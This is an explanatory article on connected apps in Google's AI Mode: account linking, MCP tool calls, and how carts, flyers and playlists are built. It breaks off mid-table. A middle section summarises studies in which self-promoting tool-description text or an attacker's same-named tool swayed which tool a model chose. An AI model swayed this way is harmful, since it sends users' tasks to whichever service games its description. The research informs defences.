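# Connected apps in Google's AI Mode: Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music

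## What Google launched in July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Google began letting people in the United States link their accounts on other services to AI Mode, the part of Google Search where users converse with an AI model and get written answers with links. AI Mode can then send a linked service a task, such as filling a grocery cart. Google calls these linked services connected apps. The feature started with Instacart for groceries, Canva for graphic design, and YouTube Music, Google's own music service.

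Google product manager Chips Mistry and engineering lead Biharck Araújo announced the feature in *Connect more of your apps to Search* (2026), with one example for each app. In their examples, a user planning a barbecue can work out a grocery list in AI Mode and add the ingredients to an Instacart cart. Someone who needs a flyer can ask Canva for template options. A user planning a party can put together a playlist in AI Mode, save it to YouTube Music and play it.

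The last step of each task happens outside Search. According to PPC Land's *Google connects Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music inside AI Mode search* (2026), which draws on Google's help documentation, users check out and track orders in Instacart, listen to music in YouTube Music, and change or download designs in Canva. This hand-off, where the user leaves AI Mode to finish the task in the app, matters most for groceries because money is involved. AI Mode may put the wrong item in a cart, but a person still has to open the cart and pay for it.

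At launch, the feature worked only in the US and only in English, although AI Mode itself had by then reached more than 200 countries and territories. Google said that each app's availability would also vary by location, language and device. Users had to meet each app's own age requirement. Mistry and Araújo wrote that the rollout was "starting" that week, so an eligible user might not have seen the feature on the first day.

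### AI Mode and the Gemini app

In Google's AI Mode, the user can write a full question, read an answer that the model composes from what it finds instead of a ranked page of links, and then ask a follow-up. SiliconANGLE's *Google AI Mode gets more useful with Canva, Instacart and YouTube* (2026) calls it a "conversational search tool" and treats the July launch as a significant expansion, because AI Mode could now complete some basic tasks as well as answer questions. Google opened AI Mode to all US adults in May 2025 and added more than 40 countries and territories that October. It has since merged AI Mode with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, into a single search experience.

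In May 2026, Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) reported that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users and that its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, a rate that compounds to more than sixteenfold in a year. The most recent user count appears to be the one that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave with the second-quarter results in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). He again gave the figure as more than one billion monthly active users, so it does not show how much the audience has grown since May. Pichai gave other measures with the October results. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, and that Search queries as a whole were growing faster, year on year, than at any time in five years.

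These are all worldwide figures for AI Mode or for Search as a whole. They don't show how many people have linked an app.

AI Mode's billion is separate from the figure for the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant, which users open as a chatbot rather than a search engine. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the app passed one billion monthly active users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. The Gemini app had connected apps before Search did, and it still has many more. Google also offers Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks in the background while the user does something else. Spark could reach Instacart and Canva about two months before AI Mode could.

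An AI model acts on another company's service through tools. A tool is one action an app offers the model, such as searching products or adding an item to a cart. The app's developer writes a tool description for each tool to tell the model what it does and when to use it. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

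PPC Land reports that Spark's first connections used MCP. Mistry and Araújo do not name a protocol in the July announcement for Search. According to AndroidGuys' *Google Search and Gemini Add Grocery, Credit, and Tax Tools* (2026), the connections to Target and three supermarket chains that Google added in November use a different standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol. Google developed this protocol with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart and announced it in January 2026. In July, PPC Land distinguished connected apps, which pass the user on to a partner's app, from Google's projects for completing a purchase on the spot, including this protocol, but the distinction was less clear by November.

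### Connected apps and Personal Intelligence

Google has another feature that involves linking apps to AI Mode, and the names are easy to confuse. Personal Intelligence is an opt-in feature that uses a person's own data, such as Gmail messages or Google Photos, to tailor their answers. In an example on a Google help page, a user asks for ideas for a family weekend away or for clothes for a coming trip. AI Mode might look through past purchases in Gmail, or through the photo library, and adjust its suggestions to the hobbies and brands it finds there. It doesn't change anything in the user's accounts.

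A connected app works in the other direction. AI Mode sends a task to a service, which adds something to the user's account, such as a full cart or a new playlist. The two features can work together, and Mistry and Araújo promise "even more tailored responses" to people who use both. They give no example, but a plausible one would be a grocery list that takes account of the user's past purchases.

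Google's labels don't make the difference clear. Google first brought Personal Intelligence to AI Mode as an experiment for paying subscribers in the US. The instructions in Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* send those users to a setting called "Connected Content Apps", where they can connect Gmail and Photos. That setting is unrelated to Instacart or Canva. In the Gemini app, however, "connected apps" covers both kinds of link. Rao (2026), in *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search*, gives finding something in Gmail and booking a table through OpenTable as two examples of the same feature.

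Not every connected app in Search fits the outward pattern, either. In September Google added two services for fantasy football, a game in which people pick teams of real players and score points based on their performance. Sood (2026) explains in *Google wants to save you from your next bad fantasy football decision* that AI Mode uses the person's actual roster to suggest which players to start and which unclaimed ones to pick up. The link brings data in, much as Personal Intelligence does, but from a Yahoo or Sleeper account instead of Gmail. Experian credit checks, which came to Search in November, also mostly involve looking something up. The direction in which data moves is therefore a good first guide to telling the two features apart, but it misclassifies some of the newer apps.

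### Timeline

Google tried out connected apps in its assistant well before it brought them to Search. Since July, it has announced something new for one of the two products about once a month.

- October 2024: Google improved the Gemini assistant's links to services such as Gmail, Maps and YouTube, under the name Extensions. This is the earliest step in PPC Land's chronology of the feature.
- January 14, 2026: Google launched Personal Intelligence for subscribers to the Gemini app.
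- May 19, 2026: Google introduced Gemini Spark at I/O, its annual developer conference, for US users only. PPC Land lists Canva, OpenTable and Instacart as the first apps it could use.
- June 30, 2026: Google brought Spark to Mac computers, in a test version for subscribers to its Ultra plan, and added more apps, including Dropbox and Zillow Rentals.
- July 16, 2026: Connected apps began to reach AI Mode, with Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music.
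- August 12, 2026: Google announced a large batch of apps for the Gemini app alone. Lowe (2026), in *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services*, names Ticketmaster, Pandora, Wix and Zocdoc among them, along with Angi and Thumbtack, two services for finding tradespeople.
- September 9, 2026: Yahoo Fantasy and Sleeper joined AI Mode. Ho (2026), in *Get ready for the game with new football features in Search*, presented custom fantasy recommendations as part of a wider set of football features for Search.
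- October 28, 2026: Mistry and Lowe (2026), in *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place*, announced the Connected Apps Platform, a programme through which developers can submit apps to Search and the Gemini app. It opened as a preview for developers in the US.
- November 20, 2026: Google's *Get your year-end tasks done with new Connected Apps* (2026) announced more grocery shops and a credit-score service for Search, with home services to follow in the coming weeks.
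- November 23, 2026: Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, announced that users could link Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app to Personal Intelligence in AI Mode.

The Spark entries are less certain than the rest because reports differ on which apps Spark had in May and which arrived in June. PPC Land's own figures don't quite match, since it counts five additions in June but says they roughly doubled a list of three.

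The November 23 announcement was also about linking apps, but it belongs to Personal Intelligence. Linking Wallet lets AI Mode read more of the data that Google already holds. According to TechRepublic's *Google Search Can Now Use Wallet Data* (2026), AI Mode can now use that data for questions about spending and card rewards. The Wallet link began rolling out the same day, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow within weeks, according to ケータイ Watch's Japanese report *Google検索「AIモード」、Googleウォレットやドライブと連携できるように* (2026).

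Connected apps have usually come to Search second. Instacart and Canva worked with Spark before they worked with AI Mode, and Experian was in the Gemini app before it came to Search. Angi and Thumbtack joined the Gemini app in August, but in late November Google was still promising them for Search "in the coming weeks". The shops added on November 20 were an exception. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini’s latest Connected Apps additions include Target and major grocery chains*, reports that they were new to both Gemini and Search.

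### Which apps work in Search

In October Google said there were "more than 50" connected apps, counting the Gemini app and Search together. That day, Rao could list only five that worked in Search: the three from July and the two fantasy football services. The others, more than 45 apps, therefore worked only in the Gemini app.

The six apps added on November 20 bring the total number of connected apps in Search to eleven, going by Google's announcements and press reports on them. The new apps were still rolling out to US users in late November, so not everyone will have had them immediately.

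| App | What a user can do through AI Mode | Start in Search |
|---|---|---|
| Instacart | Fill a grocery cart | July 16 |
| Canva | Get design templates, for a flyer for example | July 16 |
| YouTube Music | Create and save a playlist | July 16 |
| Yahoo Fantasy Football | Get advice based on the user's own team | September 9 |
| Sleeper | Get advice based on the user's own team | September 9 |
| Albertsons | Put together a grocery order | November 20 |
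| Safeway | Put together a grocery order | November 20 |
| Shaw's | Put together a grocery order | November 20 |
| Target | Put together a grocery order | November 20 |
| Experian | Check a credit rating and look at personal loans | November 20 |
| H&R Block | Calculate taxes and estimate a refund | November 20 |

The newer apps carry somewhat more risk than a playlist tool, because a wrong tax estimate or a badly chosen loan can be expensive. AndroidGuys stresses that the Experian and H&R Block features connect to the companies' own services, unlike a chatbot giving general financial advice, but still tells users to check loan terms and tax assumptions before deciding. With the grocery chains, the remaining steps before checkout may vary by app and account.

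Google has promised at least six more apps for Search. Angi and Thumbtack are due first, if the November schedule holds. In October Google said that Adobe, the car rental company Localiza and the fitness company Peloton, which are already in the Gemini app, would come to Search "soon". The meditation app Calm is to join both Search and the Gemini app, but Google gave no date. Some of these apps may have arrived without a separate announcement. Google's help pages have a regularly updated list of the apps that Search supports.

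## How a user links an account and how an app is chosen

Users don't have to set anything up before they ask AI Mode to do a task. In Google's help article "Use and manage Connected Apps in Search", which PPC Land describes in detail, the user starts by typing a request into the "Ask anything" bar, the text box in AI Mode. If the task needs an app that the user hasn't linked, AI Mode then offers to link it. In Instacart's description, too, someone looks for dinner ideas, asks to add the ingredients to a cart, and only then connects an Instacart account.

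### Linking an account

For an outside service such as Instacart or Canva, linking usually goes like this:

1. The user asks for something in the "Ask anything" bar, such as a grocery cart of snacks for eight adults.
2. AI Mode shows a "Link" option, and the user selects it.
3. A consent screen explains what Google will be able to do with the user's account at the other service.
4. The user goes to that service's website or app, signs in and agrees to share data with Google.
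5. The service sends the user back to Google, which completes the link.

The first two steps come from the article on Search. The other three come from Google's general help page on account linking, which also covers smart-home devices and television apps. Google warns there that the process varies from app to app, so the screens for Instacart or Canva may differ. YouTube Music should be simpler, since people already sign in to it with a Google Account.

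Some services offer a shorter route that keeps the user inside the Google product. The user shares their basic Google profile, including their email address, with the service, which checks whether it already has an account under that address. If it does, the user only has to agree to the link. If it doesn't, Google tells the user to create an account with that address. Someone who signed up for a grocery service with a different email address might therefore end up with a second account that lacks their past orders.

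This kind of account linking uses OAuth, an open standard for giving one service limited access to a person's account at another. OAuth grants this access "without exposing the user's password", according to Google's *OAuth grants to new apps report*. When a user links Instacart, they type their password on Instacart's sign-in page. Instacart then sends Google a short-lived code through the user's browser, and Google's servers exchange the code for a token, a string of characters that represents the user's permission. Google includes the token in later requests, and Instacart checks it before acting on them.

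Unlike a password, a token can carry limits, known as scopes, so a service could let Google add items to a cart but not change the account's email address. The service can also cancel a token without making the user choose a new password. Linking with a token does not give Google the user's Instacart password, although the user may have saved it separately in Google's password manager.

To remove a link, the user opens the linked apps page of their Google Account, selects the app and selects "Delete all". According to PPC Land, this removes the links and stops Google from sharing Google Account data with the app. In its general instructions, Google gives a different button, "Delete link", and explains that a person can have several kinds of link with the same company. One kind, which AI Mode needs, lets Google use the person's account at the service, and another, Sign in with Google, lets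 the person log in to the service with their Google Account. "Delete all" may also remove the login, so anyone who logs in to Canva with Google may want to check what it covers first.

When the user deletes the link, Google loses access to the user's account at the other service. Features that depend on the link stop working on every device where the user is signed in to that Google Account. Groceries that AI Mode has already added should stay in the cart, because the cart belongs to the Instacart account.

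### How AI Mode settles on an app

The simplest way to choose an app is to name it in the request. A user who makes a general request can instead pick from a list of available apps. PPC Land gives three sample prompts from Google's help article, for a grocery cart, a Bollywood playlist and a flyer for a vintage clothing sale. None names an app, so Google seems to expect many people to make general requests.

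Google may also default to the last app the user chose for that kind of task. The user can switch at any time by naming another app available in AI Mode. 9to5Google reports that AI Mode displays "Asking YouTube Music" while it prepares a playlist, so the user can spot a wrong choice, although AI Mode has probably sent the request by then.

The last-used default determines which app gets the request, but Instacart users must also choose a store, because the app sells groceries from nearly 100,000 of them. Android Central's *Instacart, YouTube Music join a Connected Apps expansion in Google's AI Mode* reports that AI Mode asks for the user's preferred store before it fills the cart.

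Users so far have little choice of app for most tasks in Search. Five of the eleven apps handle groceries, but the others have little or no competition. The two fantasy football services aren't real alternatives to each other, because the advice depends on which one hosts the user's team. Users will have more choice if Adobe's app joins Canva's as planned, and Angi and Thumbtack will compete with each other from the start.

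Groceries are therefore the best example of how the default works. Suppose a user linked Instacart in July and has filled a cart through AI Mode every week since. Safeway arrives in Search in late November, and the user asks for a cart of snacks without naming an app. AI Mode will probably send the request to Instacart, the last grocery app they used, so Safeway's arrival won't affect them unless they notice it.

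Now suppose the user hears about a discount and asks AI Mode to use Safeway. AI Mode first has to offer to link their Safeway account, and the user has to sign in at Safeway before the order can go ahead. The following week, they ask for groceries again without naming an app. Safeway may now be the default because it was the last grocery app they used, even if they only meant to try it once. To switch back to Instacart, they have to name it.

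PPC Land concludes that the first service a user connects can remain the default until the user deliberately switches. This is plausible because people rarely change defaults. But AI Mode defaults to the last app used rather than the first one linked, so a single order through another app could be enough to change it.

Google says it "may" use the last-used app, but doesn't say when it would show the list instead. It also hasn't said whether the list can include apps the user hasn't linked, or in what order the apps appear. These details matter most for people who have never ordered groceries through AI Mode, since they have no last-used app.

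Google has not published how it ranks competing apps. Rijo (2026), in *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini*, points out that Google's October announcement of the Connected Apps Platform does not explain how Google decides which app handles a request. Google also has not said whether it favors its own services, such as YouTube Music. For the older Google Assistant, Google's *Manage app info from your devices* explains that data about the apps on a person's devices helps the Assistant select a music app. Google has published nothing to indicate that AI Mode does the same.

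### How language models choose between similar tools

Researchers have studied how language models choose between tools that do the same job, but not in AI Mode. Google may apply fixed rules or a separate ranking system before its model receives any tools. The studies are still relevant because companies can join the Connected Apps Platform with an MCP server, and several of the studies examine how models use the information that MCP servers provide.

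An MCP server gives the model a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a set of parameters, which are the fields the model must fill in, such as a product and a quantity. The model chooses a tool based on these entries because it has no access to the program behind the tool. It can also answer without using a tool, since someone who asks for barbecue ideas, for example, may not want a shopping cart yet. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) includes this option in its formal account of the process.

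At least one other Google product, the workplace AI product Gemini Enterprise, relies on descriptions in this way. Google Cloud's *Write effective MCP server descriptions and instructions* says that a server's description helps determine when Gemini Enterprise sends requests to it. AI Mode could well work similarly, but Google hasn't documented that.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly models choose among services that can all handle the same request. They took real online services from a large marketplace and sorted them into ten groups of five, each covering one job, such as weather forecasts or translation. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five services could answer. Each model saw each request five times, with the list rotated so that every service came first once.

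Their measure of bias compares each tool's share of the choices, P, with the equal share it would get from a fair choice among K tools:

δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

The result is the fraction of choices that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. With five tools, it ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.8 for a model that always picks the same tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model in the test, averaged 0.365. A model would get the same score if it sent about 56% of requests to one tool and 11% to each of the other four.

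Blankenstein and colleagues also applied the formula to list positions, and Gemini scored 0.306. All seven models showed substantial bias towards both particular tools and particular positions, but the balance differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest tool bias, at 0.249, and the highest position bias, at 0.504. Models seem to rely on list order when no tool stands out. A company that runs such a system can easily deal with position bias by shuffling the list each time.

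A preference for a particular tool is harder to remove. The best predictor of whether a tool was chosen was how closely the meaning of its text matched the request, though no factor fully explained the choices. Extra training on text full of one service's details also increased the bias of a small model, Qwen3-8B, towards that service. Apps that have been written about widely might benefit in the same way, but the experiment used an artificially high concentration of such text and didn't test famous brands.

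App developers can't control what a model read in training, but they write their own tool descriptions. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested two tools that were identical except for a line added to one description, which called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, both used the edited tool more than seven times as often as the original.

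The most recent of these experiments, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), used newer models and separated the possible causes more carefully. Li, Qiao and Gao tested five models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, in August and September 2026. They wrote 50 requests for each of five tasks and offered the models two, three or five tools that differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. They also varied the order of the tools to separate the effect of each difference from the effect of a tool's place in the list.

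Of the tasks Li and colleagues tested, placing an order is the closest to filling a grocery cart. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose among three ordering tools. A description that explained more about a tool's inputs or outputs multiplied the odds that the model picked it by about seven (β = 1.98, where e^β is the odds multiplier). Listing the order details as separate fields, instead of packing them into one container, multiplied the odds by about twelve (β = 2.51). Changing the server's name made no measurable difference in this task.

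Names had weaker and less consistent effects across the study. When the tools differed only in their names, models often picked whichever came first. Parameters had the largest effects, which is surprising because they mainly specify how to call a tool after the model has chosen it. In an email task, renaming the recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the edited tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it "receiver" instead left the share between 35% and 51%. The likely reason is that "recipient_id" looks like a field for an account number, while the request gave an email address.

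The models did respond to real differences between tools. When a request required copying in another person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. A grocery app with a feature its rivals lack, such as booking a delivery time, might therefore be chosen for requests that mention that feature, however the rivals word their descriptions.

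Li and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, so a model that reasons for longer before choosing might be less easily swayed. But reasoning doesn't seem to remove the bias completely, because Blankenstein and colleagues still found a strong bias when their models wrote out a short chain of reasoning.

It is also unclear how often near-identical tools compete outside the laboratory. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a random sample of 400 servers from a public registry and found no tools by different authors with nearly the same text. This suggests that close copies are uncommon, but it is weaker evidence about competing tools. Two grocery apps can do the same job and describe it in quite different words, and a sample of 400 would miss most pairs of similar tools, since both would have to be drawn.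 Li and colleagues found 169 records that shared the name "send_email" in data on 367,174 tools.

A more basic problem is that tools from different apps can share a name. MCP requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server, so two grocery apps could each offer a tool called "add_to_cart". *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) tested five AI systems on overlapping tools from different providers, one of them an attacker. The outcomes included choosing the attacker's tool, asking the user which provider they meant, and choosing inconsistently. The researchers recommend binding each tool to an identified provider. Google is well placed to do this because developers have to register their apps with it, and the "Asking YouTube Music" message suggests that AI Mode already tracks which app it is calling.

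### Google's rule on misleading descriptions

Southern (2026), in *Google Opens Connected Apps Preview For AI Mode & Gemini*, an article for the trade publication Search Engine Journal, reports that Google's policy bars misleading descriptions meant to get an app picked. The rule suggests that descriptions play some part in the choice, since it would otherwise have little purpose. Google similarly forbids developers in the Workspace Marketplace, its store for add-ons to products such as Gmail and Docs, from putting "misleading, irrelevant or excessive keywords" in a description to manipulate rankings.

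The rule should work best against false claims that someone can check. For example, Google can reject a grocery app during review if its description promises delivery within an hour across the country but the company serves only two cities. A line like "The most effective function for this purpose," from the 2025 experiment, is harder to judge because there is no obvious way to test the boast. Whether it counts as misleading depends on how strictly Google interprets its policy.

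Much of what influenced the models' choices in these studies was not misleading. A developer who explains a tool's parameters properly, or gives each one its own field, is being helpful but may still take requests away from an equally good app with sparser documentation. A rule about descriptions also can't correct for a tool's position in the list or for what a model learned in training.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a different remedy, narrowing the list to the tools that can do the job and then picking one at random. In their tests this greatly reduced the bias while still covering most tasks. It would suit weather services better than groceries, because users rarely care who supplies a forecast, but a random pick could send the same person's grocery order to a different company every week. For a user with no history in AI Mode, Google could instead show the suitable apps in random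 order and let the person choose.

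## How AI Mode builds a cart, a flyer or a playlist

After AI Mode chooses an app, it has to turn the user's plain-language request into instructions that the app's software can carry out. Google has described what the user types and what they finish in the app, but very little about the steps in between. The MCP standard is the best available guide to those steps.

Google has not confirmed that the July connections in Search use MCP, and Mistry and Araújo don't mention it. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Mode Now Connects To Your Apps* reports that Google built the Gemini app's early connections to OpenTable, Canva and Instacart on MCP, but doesn't say this about Search.

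Still, Search probably works much the same way. The Connected Apps Platform, which opened in October, requires developers to use MCP. They can run an MCP server in the cloud or use a version for Android, and they choose whether their app appears in Search, the Gemini app or both. Rijo notes that Google hasn't explained how the Android version would handle a request from a desktop computer. Instacart works with AI Mode on the desktop web, so it more likely uses a cloud server there.

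Instacart's announcement also suggests that Gemini and AI Mode share a connection. Instacart told people who had already connected through Gemini that they would need only one approval step in AI Mode. Its chief technology officer, Anirban Kundu, wrote of the company's grocery data and personalization, "We build it once; it works everywhere." How YouTube Music connects is harder to guess, because Google owns it and could use internal systems that outside developers don't see.

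### The exchange under MCP

In an MCP exchange, the model interprets the user's request, the MCP server carries out actions in the app, and a client program inside the AI product passes messages between them. Each client connects to a single server, according to Google Cloud's *Configure MCP in an AI application*, so a product that works with several servers runs several clients.

The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), puts the messages in this order:

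1. The client sends the server a "tools/list" request, and the server returns a list of its tools.
2. The model picks a tool from the list and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the server a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and those inputs.
4. The server carries out the action and returns a result.

The client then gives the result to the model, which can answer the user or call another tool. A simple task might need one call, but a grocery cart probably needs several, because the model has to look up which products the store sells before it can add one.

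The server sets the format of the inputs. In the previous version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), an input schema specifies the type of value each tool parameter accepts. A grocery app's schema might require a whole number for the quantity, so that the server can reject "a few", but this doesn't ensure that the number makes sense for the party.

The client doesn't have to fetch the list every time someone types a request. Under Model Context Protocol, servers should return their tools in the same order each time, partly so that clients can store and reuse the list. A server can also notify clients when its tools change. Google seems to fetch lists in advance, at least for apps on the new platform. Rijo describes a picture of Google's developer console in which a sample ticketing app has "5 tools synced" before its release to users.

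When a server needs more information to finish a task, it can return a result that marks the missing input, and the client sends the call again with the answer. The server may also include a string that records the task's progress. The client sends this string back with the answer, so the server can resume the task without having kept its own record of the first attempt. In one of the specification's examples, the string is an encoded location, New York.

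The July revision relies more on this approach because it removed sessions, which had let a server link requests from the same client. A server that needs to keep track of something between calls now issues an identifier, and the model includes it as an ordinary input in the next call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A cart number could be one such identifier. The revision is dated July 28, twelve days after Google launched connected apps in Search, so any MCP connections at launch probably used the earlier version.

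The exchange below is illustrative. The shop, the tool and the products are invented, and real messages contain more technical detail. Suppose the model has already searched a store and chosen two products. The client sends this request:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_to_cart",
    "arguments": {
      "cart_id": "cart-381",
      "items": [
        { "product_id": "seltzer-12-pack", "quantity": 2 },
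        { "product_id": "hummus-10-oz", "quantity": 2 }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The server replies:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "cart_id": "cart-381",
    "added": [
      { "product_id": "seltzer-12-pack", "quantity": 2 }
    ],
    "not_added": [
      { "product_id": "hummus-10-oz", "reason": "out of stock" }
    ],
    "cart_link": "link to this cart"
  }
}
```

The seltzer is now in the cart, but the hummus isn't. The model could search for another hummus and make a second call, or tell the user that the store has run out. It could also write an answer that doesn't mention the hummus. MCP delivers the server's reply to the model, but the user can only learn that the hummus is missing from the model's answer or a display of the cart.

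The e-commerce company Shopify uses a similar reply. The example in its *Cart MCP* includes a cart number and a link for continuing at the shop. An AI agent can use the number to look at the cart, change it or cancel it. The cart follows the Universal Commerce Protocol, the shopping standard that AndroidGuys linked to Target and the supermarket chains. Since Shopify's example sends a cart in that format inside an MCP message, the November grocery apps could use both standards too.

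### A grocery cart for eight adults

PPC Land (2026) quotes this prompt from Google's help article: "Make me a grocery cart of healthy snacks and drinks for 8 adults." The prompt doesn't specify products, brands, quantities, a store, a budget or how long the party will last, so AI Mode and Instacart have to supply these details or get them from the user.

Google documents the prompt, the filled cart and the checkout at Instacart. Instacart's developer documentation provides evidence for some of the steps in between. It describes an MCP server that can check which stores deliver to a place, look up items at a store, and add, swap or remove products, but it does not show that AI Mode uses this server. The order of the steps below and the division of work between the two companies are partly inferred from MCP.

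Building a cart starts with turning the prompt into a list of items and quantities. Google describes this step only in outline, in its barbecue example. Google's model seems to interpret the prompt, because under MCP the model has to fill in a tool's inputs before the server can act. It might translate "healthy" into fruit, nuts, hummus and unsweetened drinks, though another person could reasonably want protein bars and juice.

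The model has to do some arithmetic to set quantities. If it allows two cans of seltzer per person, eight adults need 16 cans. If the store sells seltzer in packs of 12, the model has to order two packs, which leaves eight extra cans. It also has to use the same unit as the app. If it enters 16 in a field that counts packs, the cart will contain 192 cans. The server would probably accept the request, since 16 is a valid whole number.

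AI Mode may use information that isn't in the prompt. Engadget's *Google AI Mode now integrates with Canva, YouTube Music and Instacart* (2026) reports that it can use a barbecue saved in the user's calendar when it builds a shopping list. The calendar entry could supply the date of the party or the number of guests if the prompt left it out. Android Central says AI Mode also gathers details from Gmail. Both use Personal Intelligence, so they should apply only to people who have turned that feature on.

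The user then chooses a store. Instacart's announcement describes a selector that shows retailers based on the delivery address, and its developer documentation lists a way to check which stores can fill an order in a given location. We can only infer how the selector fits into the exchange. AI Mode could call a tool that returns nearby stores and then display them, or Instacart's server could return an unfinished result that prompts AI Mode to get the user's choice. Either way, choosing the store before the products makes sense because stock varies between stores. If the user changes stores later, some items in the cart may have no exact equivalent at the new one.

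Next, each item on the list has to be matched to a specific product. "Seltzer", for example, has to become a particular brand, flavor and pack size. Instacart's developer documentation shows that its server can look up items across a retailer's inventory. Kundu writes that in AI Mode, Instacart recommends products based on the household's shopping preferences and on what nearby stores have available. Instacart therefore seems to do a good part of the matching itself, with the household's shopping history and a catalog of 22 million items to draw on.

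Neither Google nor Instacart has explained exactly how they divide the work of choosing products. Instacart might return one product for each item, or it might return several and leave Google's model to choose among them. If the cart contains sugary soda, the user can't tell from the cart whether Google's model misunderstood "healthy" or Instacart matched a vague item such as "drinks" to something the household often buys.

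Google says that AI Mode then adds the items to the Instacart cart, but doesn't say how many calls this takes. For a list of ten items, a server that handles one item at a time would need ten searches and ten additions, while one that accepts whole lists could need only two calls. Fewer calls would usually mean a shorter wait, but the model would have to deal with any missing products all at once.

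Before paying, the user can check the items and ask for changes in the same conversation. Kundu's examples include "Avoid products with lactose" and "Increase quantities to serve eight." The model needs access to the cart's current contents to make such changes, and Instacart's developer documentation lists tracking "the current order state" among the server's functions, along with swapping and removing products. Someone who can't tolerate lactose should still read the labels, because neither company has described how such a request affects the choice of products, and a model that chose a snack by its name could easily miss milk powder in the ingredients.

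Google clearly documents the last step, the hand-off to Instacart for checkout. Instacart says members of Instacart+, its paid program, keep their benefits and discounts.

### A flyer in Canva

A Canva request starts the same way, but the result is less clear. Google's announcement mentions only template options, which are ready-made designs with sample text for the user to replace. According to PPC Land, however, Google's help article refers to creating custom designs.

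In an example from Android Authority's *Google Search's AI Mode can now handle tasks beyond the search bar* (2026), Canva returns a "ready-made design" for a colorful, tropical-themed invitation to a party next Saturday. According to Android Central, several designs appear in the conversation, and the user can tap any of them to edit it in Canva.

Both descriptions could be right, since finding a template and making a new design could be separate tools. Canva's help page about AI assistants tells users they can ask Gemini to find, create and edit designs, but it doesn't establish which of these functions work in AI Mode. According to Google's documentation, Search users edit designs in Canva itself, so they may not be able to fix a headline from the conversation.

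In an MCP exchange, the model would have to fit the request to the inputs Canva's tool accepts. One of Google's sample prompts is for a retro, grainy flyer in neutral earth tones for a weekend pop-up sale of vintage clothing. The model might send "flyer" as the type of design, the colors and texture as the style, and the sale as the subject. If the tool has only one text field, the model could put the whole description there. Canva would then return previews and a link to an editable version.

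A prompt for a flyer may also leave out facts the flyer needs. A prompt about a weekend sale may describe the look and the occasion but not the address or opening hours, so the draft can only omit them, use placeholder text or make them up. Dates are likely to cause problems too. "Next Saturday" in Android Authority's example could mean the coming Saturday or the one after, and the model has to choose one before it can put a date on the invitation.

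Engadget reports that AI Mode can also take details of an upcoming party from the user's calendar. This should help it get the date right, provided it finds the right entry. It might also add details the user didn't mean to make public, such as a home address, so it's worth checking the flyer's text before downloading it.

Choosing among several designs is easier than checking a cart. People can usually tell at a glance whether they like a flyer, and they can ignore the ones they don't. With groceries, AI Mode builds a single cart, which the user has to check item by item.

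### A playlist in YouTube Music

AI Mode can take a playlist closer to completion than a flyer or a cart. *Google AI Mode adds more Connected Apps, including YouTube Music*, Li's article for the technology site 9to5Google, describes a card of songs that appears within the answer. An "Add to library" button saves the playlist, and a "Play" button opens YouTube Music. According to Android Central, the card also shows an AI-written title, the number of songs and the total playing time.

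Accounts differ on which system picks the songs. In Google's party example, AI Mode curates the playlist, whereas Android Authority says YouTube Music puts one together at AI Mode's request. Under Google's account, its model would name the songs and YouTube Music would look them up in its catalog. Under Android Authority's, the model would send a description, such as "laid-back barbecue", and YouTube Music would choose the songs.

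The two arrangements would tend to produce different mistakes. A model that names songs from memory may miss recent releases or name a song that doesn't exist. Searching the catalog should catch the invented song, but it could also return a different track with a similar title. A music service that works from a description would return only real tracks, but some might fit the description too loosely.

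Another of Google's sample prompts is a request for the top trending Bollywood songs from the past ten years. YouTube Music presumably has data on what people play, which would be a better basis for an answer than a model's memory. But the prompt could mean either songs released in the past ten years that are popular now or the biggest hits of each year.

A Tom's Guide reviewer tried a more demanding request in July for *I used Google AI Mode to create new YouTube Music playlists instantly*. The reviewer asked AI Mode for 25 tracks by new and underground artists from the past 12 to 18 months, across seven genres including house, metal and K-pop, and told it to save the playlist. AI Mode returned exactly 25 tracks, roughly in the order the prompt listed the genres. The reviewer enjoyed them but didn't report checking whether each artist was new or each song recent enough.

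AI Mode then suggested more prompts, including one for songs by emerging bands with fewer than 100,000 streams. The model can pass that limit on only if YouTube Music's tool can filter songs by number of streams. Otherwise, it may still return a playlist of obscure-sounding bands, and the user would have to look up the figures to find out whether the limit had any effect.

Tom's Guide tells users to ask AI Mode to save the playlist, but its instructions also include the "Add to library" button, so it is safest to press it. Playlists that AI Mode creates eventually expire, according to Android Central, and Google recommends saving any that the user wants to keep. Neither specifies how long the playlists last.

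### What AI Mode leaves to the user

All three tasks end with a hand-off to the app, but the amount of work left at that point varies considerably.

| App | What AI Mode completes | What the user still does | Undoing a mistake |
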